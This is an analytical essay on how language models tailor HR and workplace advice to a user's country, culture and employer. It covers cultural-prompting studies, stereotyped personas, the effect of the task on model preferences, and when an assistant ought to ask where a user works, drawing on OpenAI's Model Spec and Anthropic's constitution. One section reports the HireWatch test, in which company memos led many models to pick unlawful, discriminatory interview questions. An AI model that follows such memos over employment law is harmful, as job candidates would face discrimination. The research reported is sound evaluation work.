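A model that can predict how people in a country tend to answer a survey may not use that information when it gives advice. In their study of the United States and China, Luther and Brown changed questions such as "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" to make sure the models answered. A model that changes its answer when the prompt names China may therefore be estimating how Chinese people feel. Working out what a Chinese employee should do about a manager would be a further step.

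The scoring can also make a small change in an answer look like a large cultural shift. Hofstede's power distance score depends partly on how important respondents say it is that a boss consults employees about their work. Changing the answer from "very important" to "of moderate importance" raises the score by 35 points, more than a third of the total difference that Luther and Brown allow for a strong match. A model could change its answer this way and still recommend the same steps to an employee.

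*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), a study of translation between English and Japanese, gives the hypothetical example of a model that gives questionnaire answers favouring strong hierarchy but still writes a blunt email to a superior. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of cultural prompting, also warned against assuming that survey results apply to other uses.

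However, naming the user's country can change the advice. Jeripity Venkata, who scored advice on a five-point scale from collectivist to individualist, also tested the effect of adding a sentence such as "I am from Nigeria." The Nigerian results are the easiest to interpret because all the prompts were in English. Naming Nigeria lowered the average score from 4.17 to 3.78, which is still on the individualist side of the scale. This drop of 0.39 is much larger than the 0.06 difference between two sets of scores for the same English prompts with no country named, one judged as advice to a Nigerian and the other as advice to an American.

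The sentence about Nigeria therefore changed the priorities in the advice, at least in the judges' view. The scores do not show whether the models recommended different steps, and only one of the ten dilemmas concerned a manager. Across all countries except the United States, average scores were almost the same for prompts that named the country in English (3.71) and in the local language (3.74). This is partly because using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist.

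### How a country persona becomes a stereotype

A country's name gives a model very little information about an individual, so the model fills in the rest. When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, it once chose organising bike tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories, with stops for craft beer. When answering as a Russian, Llama 3.1 began several answers with "Comrade, my answer is". These are mostly changes of vocabulary and are easy to notice. A stereotype that changes the recommended steps is harder to spot. For instance, a model might tell a Japanese employee never to disagree with a manager, even in a company that encourages debate.

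Users can also introduce the stereotype in their prompts. In a March 2026 post for SHRM, an American association for HR professionals, outside contributors Ellen Kim and Mo-Yun Lei Fong suggest having AI role-play a difficult conversation with an employee from Brazil. Their sample prompt tells the model to reflect Brazilian norms of warmth, relationship-building and personal connection before discussing performance. The model will then probably play a warm Brazilian who wants to talk about family first, whatever the real employee is like. The manager may take this as confirmation of the stereotype, although it came from the prompt.

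Kim and Fong recommend that someone who knows the language and culture review the result. They also cite research on *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness, which found that leading models responded correctly only 34% to 42% of the time. Role-play may still help a manager notice that a direct opening could go badly. Details about the individual, such as "She prefers written feedback and has worked here for ten years", would be more useful than a nationality.

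Jeripity Venkata sees evidence of a stereotype in the advice for Japan, which was more collectivist than the survey benchmark. In Japanese, naming the country lowered the average score from 3.90 to 3.63, further from the benchmark of about 4.1. But the benchmark gives Japan exactly 5.00 on four dilemmas. The paper describes such values as the end of the survey's answer scale, which a national average could reach only if every respondent gave the most extreme answer. More likely, the calculation gave 5.00 to the highest-scoring country, which would make Japan high compared with other countries but not necessarily very individualist. The models may have stereotyped Japanese users, but this benchmark can't show that they did.

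### Do a model's preferences survive a change of task?

The task can change a model's apparent priorities even when the prompt contains no persona. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. The models chose either in answer to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

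In one experiment, language models compared 15 countries on matters such as which has the more interesting culture and which is more democratic. Changing the task significantly changed their choices in 37% of comparisons between two tasks. Llama 3.3 70B also had a rate of 37%, while rewording the question significantly changed its choices in 10% of comparisons and changing the randomness of its answers did so in 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, at 55%.

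In the other experiment, the models ranked 50 good and bad outcomes, such as saving a life, gaining money and a nuclear war. The overall order was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another in each of the five tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure probably overstates the effect of the task, because random error would make the highest of five estimates exceed the lowest even if the true rate never changed. Between any two tasks, the rates differed by a factor of 1.55 on average.

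Models therefore kept strong preferences more consistently across tasks than narrow ones. Trhlik and colleagues did not test workplace advice, but a model giving it might always put an employee's safety above office harmony, yet weigh harmony against keeping a written record differently when drafting a complaint than when answering "What should I do?" They could not tell whether the models' preferences changed or the models were guessing what a teacher or a Reddit audience would want to read.

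The plain question also influenced the answers. It produced formal, essay-like reasoning with many qualifications, and its rankings of outcomes were among the furthest from those for other tasks. A default rate measured with one plain wording may therefore not apply when someone asks the same model to write a letter.

### When company policy conflicts with the law

Orders from within a company can change a model's recommendations far more than a description of the job can. *HireWatch*, a test that compared 18 models with HR professionals, involved choosing 25 interview questions from a list of 200. The researchers classified 50 of the 200 as unlawful under federal discrimination law, so random choices would have been unlawful 25% of the time.

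The prompts first gave the job title, then added duties and working conditions. With these details alone, no model exceeded an average of 6.6% unlawful questions. The researchers then added one of four memos:

- a hiring manager asked about candidates' health and home life
- a senior leader played down the hiring guidelines
- a company policy required assessment of prohibited topics
- an insurer required candidates to have no existing medical conditions

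All four memos increased the share of unlawful questions, and the policy and insurance memos had the largest effects. With reasoning mode switched off, Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 0% with only the job title and duties to 63.4% with the policy memo, or about 16 of the 25 questions. Nine of the 18 models did worse than the HR professionals under the same policy. When given the memos, newer OpenAI models produced a much smaller share of unlawful questions than older ones. With the insurance memo, for example, the share was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini, 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4.

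A detailed instruction to obey employment law that named the relevant statutes lowered the typical model's rate by 10.6 percentage points under the policy memo. Adding extracts from the laws made almost no further difference. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned the law but needed an instruction to apply it. If so, an employer could reduce the risk with a short addition to the prompt, though a user under pressure from a manager may not think to add one.

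These changes affected the recommended steps, not just the wording. However, the memos contained instructions for the model, so the test does not show that a description such as "We are a family business" would have a similar effect. The job descriptions had little influence. With a memo added, average rates varied by only 1.8 points across job types.

### Stating the size of the employer

No published study appears to have tested how HR advice changes when only the employer's stated size changes. In the strategy experiment, a multinational and a start-up differ in age, funding and usually industry as well as size. *HireWatch* gave every model the same employer, a private company with 50 employees, a size chosen to exceed the federal thresholds for discrimination law.

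Reducing that number to 12 would be a simple extension. Most of the federal rules in the test would no longer apply, but state law might still prohibit the questions, and asking about a candidate's pregnancy would still be bad practice. A good assistant should therefore choose the same questions for both companies and change only its explanation of the law. A test that counted only the recommended steps would miss this useful change.

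The steps recommended to an employee with a complaint should depend on the size of the company, because a company of 12 may have no HR department. A persona could make the advice worse. A user who writes "Act as an experienced HR director" may only want expertise, but the persona also implies an organisation large enough to employ an HR director. The model may therefore recommend the procedures such a director would use, even if the user has said that the company has 12 employees. Researchers could test this by comparing that prompt with "Act as an adviser to very small businesses" and counting how many replies to each rely on an HR department.

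## What should an assistant do when it does not know where the user works?

An assistant that does not know where the user works should usually start with advice that holds almost anywhere, add the one or two conditions that would change the next step, and ask which country the user works in and how large the employer is. If a wrong guess could cause the user to lose a legal claim, the assistant should ask before stating any rule.

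### Five ways to answer

Suppose a user asks, "My manager keeps taking credit for my work. What should I do?" The table compares five ways to respond without knowing the country or the employer.

| Response | Friction | Length | Privacy | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | One more message | Short | The user decides what to reveal | Low, if the user replies |
| Answer for one country and name it | None if the guess is right | Short | No personal data needed | Moderate, but easy to see |
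| Give a short conditional answer | Some extra reading | Medium | No personal data needed | Low for the cases it covers |
| Stay generic | The user has to ask again | Short | No personal data needed | Low, but the advice is little use |
| Infer the location | None | Short | Uses data in ways the user may not expect | Moderate, and hard to see |

An assistant can give the most accurate advice if it first asks about both the user's country and their employer. If the user says only that they work in Ireland, the assistant can work out which law applies but not whether there is an HR department. The drawback is that the user has to write another message, which they may not want to do just after a bad meeting.

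Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants either ask for the missing location or state the scope of the answer. Answering for one named country is quick, and a reader in Dublin who sees "In the United States" knows to ask again. But an assistant can name the country and still assume a particular kind of employer. "In the United States, report it to HR" is poor advice for someone in an American firm of six, which may have no HR department, so the assistant should state both the country and the kind of employer it is assuming.

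Conditional answers can become very long. Four countries and three sizes of employer make 12 combinations, too many to cover separately in an answer about a slide deck. But most of the combinations share a first step, so the answer needs a condition only where the next step changes. Three sentences might be enough: "Raise it privately with your manager, and keep the drafts and emails that show your part. If that fails and your employer has an HR department or employee representatives, go to them. If your manager owns the business, nobody inside can overrule them, so first decide how much the job matters to you."

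The advice to "raise it through the appropriate channels" is difficult to act on, though it is hard to fault. It is also less neutral than it looks, because it assumes that such channels exist.

Inferring the location takes no effort from the user, but the user may never notice a mistake. Account data are a better clue than the language of the question, but a billing address only shows where someone pays for the service, and a network address only shows roughly where they are connected. A nurse who lives in Bratislava and commutes to Vienna generally works under Austrian law, even if their account data point to Slovakia.

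Using memories of earlier chats is riskier for privacy, because people tell an assistant things they would not tell an employer. OpenAI addressed this in the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, gives the example of a user who once told the model she was pregnant. The model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. Similarly, an assistant helping with a complaint could use a remembered city to find the right law, but should keep a remembered illness out of the letter unless the user asks to include it.

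### When is it worth asking?

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's assumption is wrong, *C* the cost to the user if it is, and *A* the cost of asking, which is mostly the user's time. Asking is worthwhile when

$$pC > A.$$

The following figures are invented. Suppose that replying to a question costs the user 50 cents' worth of time.

An employee asks how to word an email about the credit for a project without sounding bitter. The assistant has to guess how direct people are in that workplace, and it has a 40% chance of guessing wrong. The employee would then spend €1 worth of time softening two sentences, so the expected cost of guessing is 0.40 × €1 = €0.40. This is less than the €0.50 cost of asking, so the assistant should write the email without asking.

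Now suppose the employer dismisses the employee, who asks the assistant in German how long they have to file a claim. The assistant is 95% sure that the user works in Germany. There is a 5% chance that they work in Austria, where the deadline can be a week shorter, and losing the claim would cost them €5,000. Guessing has an expected cost of 0.05 × €5,000 = €250, or 500 times the cost of asking. The assistant should therefore ask, even though it is much more likely to guess correctly here than in the email example.

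The €250 is an overestimate, because many people file early and would meet either deadline. If only one in 50 Austrian users who were given the German deadline lost the claim, a wrong answer would cost €100 on average. The expected cost of guessing would then be €5, still ten times the cost of asking.

An assistant can also say which country it is assuming. If 90% of the Austrian users would notice the words "In Germany, you have three weeks" and correct the assistant, the expected cost falls from €5 to €0.50. Asking also costs €0.50, so the two options would be equally good in this case.

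Another drawback of asking is that some users never reply. If the assistant gives no advice until it knows the country, those users learn nothing about deadlines. A better reply combines a warning with the question: "You may have two weeks or less to challenge a dismissal, so I'd contact a union or advice service now. Which country do you work in?" The warning also helps if the model doesn't know the law of the country the user names.

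### What developers tell their models

OpenAI (2025) gave its models much the same rule in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, telling them to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. They should first look for the missing information in the context or in trusted sources. They should then attempt an answer and mention what would improve it, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear.

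Two of the examples concern ambiguous names. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, say so, and invite a correction. Asking whether the user means New York or Minnesota counts as a violation. If a user asks who is on the Giants' roster, the model should ask which of three teams the user means or cover them all, unless its memory shows that the user supports one of them. Guessing San Francisco without that evidence is also a violation.

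Questions about dismissal are closer to the Giants example, since there is no obvious country to assume. They also carry a danger, absent from both examples, that the user won't notice a wrong guess. A user who meant Rochester, Minnesota, will see the mistake as soon as the answer names New York, but an Irish employee who reads "employment is usually at-will" may not realise that this describes another country.

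OpenAI has since replaced that edition, but its approach to missing information seems to have changed little. KIberblick reports that models should disclose an assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user if the bank details on an invoice have changed. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), models must also distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred. A model should therefore give more weight to a user saying "I work in Leeds" than to their British spelling.

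These documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message and look for the response that would be best across all of them. Anthropic offers this exercise mainly for requests that could be harmful, but it also suits the question about the manager. That question might come from an engineer in Ohio, a waiter in Athens or a clerk in a family firm in Pune, and an answer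 that relies on an HR department would fail at least some of them.

### Do models ask, and does it help?

*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports on seven workshops held in August 2023 with 20 lawyers, academics and law students. The participants examined realistic queries, some about employment disputes, and considered seven kinds of response, from refusing to help to recommending an action. They generally preferred responses that gave information over ones that gave a legal judgement. Some suggested that models ask follow-up questions to sharpen the user's question and draw out the relevant facts. The user's location was among the 25 factors that affected the participants' views.

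All but two of the participants were based in the United States, where the law restricts who may give legal advice, so they may have been especially wary of definite answers. The workshops recorded what experts preferred but did not test whether follow-up questions helped anyone.

Current models probably ask too few questions. In Escher and colleagues' audit, lawyers who reviewed conversations found that chatbots often failed to ask for facts they needed. Wang and Suresh regard asking for the country as a cautious response, but it is not a separate category among their six labels, so their results do not show how often models asked.

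The evidence that users benefit from follow-up questions is only indirect. In Malaviya and colleagues' study, the follow-up questions and answers changed which model the evaluators preferred, but language models wrote both. A real employee might not know how many people the company employs, or might lose patience and leave.

A direct test would randomly assign people to an assistant that asks where they work, one that states its assumptions, or one that does neither. Researchers would check whether each person could name a suitable next step and the right deadline, and count how many left before getting any advice. Satisfaction ratings would not be enough, because a user who gets confident advice for the wrong country has no reason to complain until the deadline has passed.

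### The case for a default

A default makes sense when nearly everyone who uses a service works in the same place. A company that builds an assistant for Australian cafés should tell the model that its users work in Australia, because asking every customer for their country would annoy them. An employer that provides its own assistant can tell the model which bodies and procedures the workplace has.

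A general assistant may also have more reason to assume a default country than its mix of users would suggest, because people who take their country for granted are less likely to mention it. Suppose half of the people who ask about work are American. If 90% of the Americans and 60% of the others leave out their country, Americans ask 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60% of the questions that don't name a country.

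An American default would still be wrong for the other 40%. Irish employees, for example, would have to correct the assistant every time they asked for advice, while Americans would never have to. Wang and Suresh cite a guide from Yerty that describes how this could harm people in British employment disputes, where chatbots apply another country's law and miss tribunal deadlines. An American majority also would not justify assuming that the user works for a large employer.

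OpenAI defends written defaults partly because they make a model's behaviour more predictable. This helps developers, who can read and change the defaults, but it helps an employee only if the assistant states what it has assumed.

Advice to keep records suits many legal systems and is the strongest candidate for a universal default. The assistant still has to be careful about the kind of record. Secretly recording a conversation with a manager may be lawful in New York but would usually be a crime in Germany. When the user's country is unknown, advice to write down what was said and when is much safer.

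### Should advice follow local custom?

Even when an assistant knows the user's country and employer, it still has to decide what to recommend. One user might write that nobody in their office ever complains about a manager. Another might work for a six-person firm whose owner has offered €600 in cash for months of unpaid overtime, because that is how people there settle such things. Suppose the law entitles this employee to €1,500.

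Respect for the user's autonomy is a reason to help with the customary solution. The employee knows the workplace, has to live with the result, and may care more about the job than the money. OpenAI takes a similar position in the current Model Spec. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes allows the model to point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

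But autonomy also requires information. An employee who accepts €600 without knowing about the €1,500 has not really chosen to give up €900. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI classed deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. It also said that localisation in its own consumer products must not override principles of this rank unless the law requires it. An assistant that left out a legal right because local people seldom use it would arguably break both rules.

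People who put worker protection first would have the assistant argue against the owner's offer. A custom of not complaining benefits those in charge, and many employment rights exist because individual employees have little bargaining power. A private settlement can also keep colleagues from learning that they have similar claims. Some laws limit such settlements for these reasons. In Germany, for example, employees need a court settlement to give up minimum-wage pay they have already earned, so a private agreement would not cancel that part of the debt.

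But encouraging a claim does not always protect the employee. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of recovering the €1,500, so it is worth €1,200 on average, €600 more than the owner's offer. If claiming raises the chance of losing the job by 10 percentage points, and losing it would cost the employee €8,000, the added risk costs €800 on average. That exceeds the €600 gain, so the settlement is the better choice. The claim is better for someone who is about to leave anyway. The assistant can explain this trade-off, but the employee has to judge the risk and decide how much the job is worth.

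Cultural pluralists might object that filing a formal complaint is itself a custom that large American employers helped to spread, and that a global assistant could push everyone towards it. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. The objection has some force, since informal solutions are not a sign of a backward workplace, and Acas recommends them in Britain too. The objection is weaker when a country's law and its customs conflict. India's requirement for grievance committees is as much a part of India as any habit of deferring to the boss, so an assistant that mentions only the habit takes one side in a local disagreement.

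The assistant may also be wrong about how people in the user's office raise problems, because a guess based only on the country is likely to be a stereotype. If the user has described how they do it, the assistant should rely on that description. Otherwise it can ask.

OpenAI's guidance does not resolve the dispute. *Introducing the Model Spec* shows that the first edition, from 2024, already included respect for social norms among its objectives, but as part of reflecting well on the company. According to 日本時事新聞, the October 2026 edition has a new principle that models should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. If several reasonable approaches fit those norms and the user would probably want to compare them, the model should briefly explain the important trade-offs. This is sensible advice for choosing between a private conversation and an email, but it is less helpful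 when the norm is to stay silent and the law gives the employee a right to complain.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which makes them little help in difficult cases. 日本時事新聞 describes one in which a user who once asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets now wants a chocolate cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. That case is fairly easy because the user made the rule and can set it aside, whereas an employee who writes "we don't complain here" did not make the rule and may suffer for breaking it.

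A reasonable compromise is to follow local custom on how to raise a problem and the law on what the user is owed. The assistant could tell the employee with unpaid overtime that the law probably entitles them to about €1,500, and that a claim has a deadline and could put the job at risk. It could then offer to draft a polite, private message asking the owner for more than €600. If even that message might lead to dismissal, the assistant should suggest that the employee speak to a union or a free advice service first.
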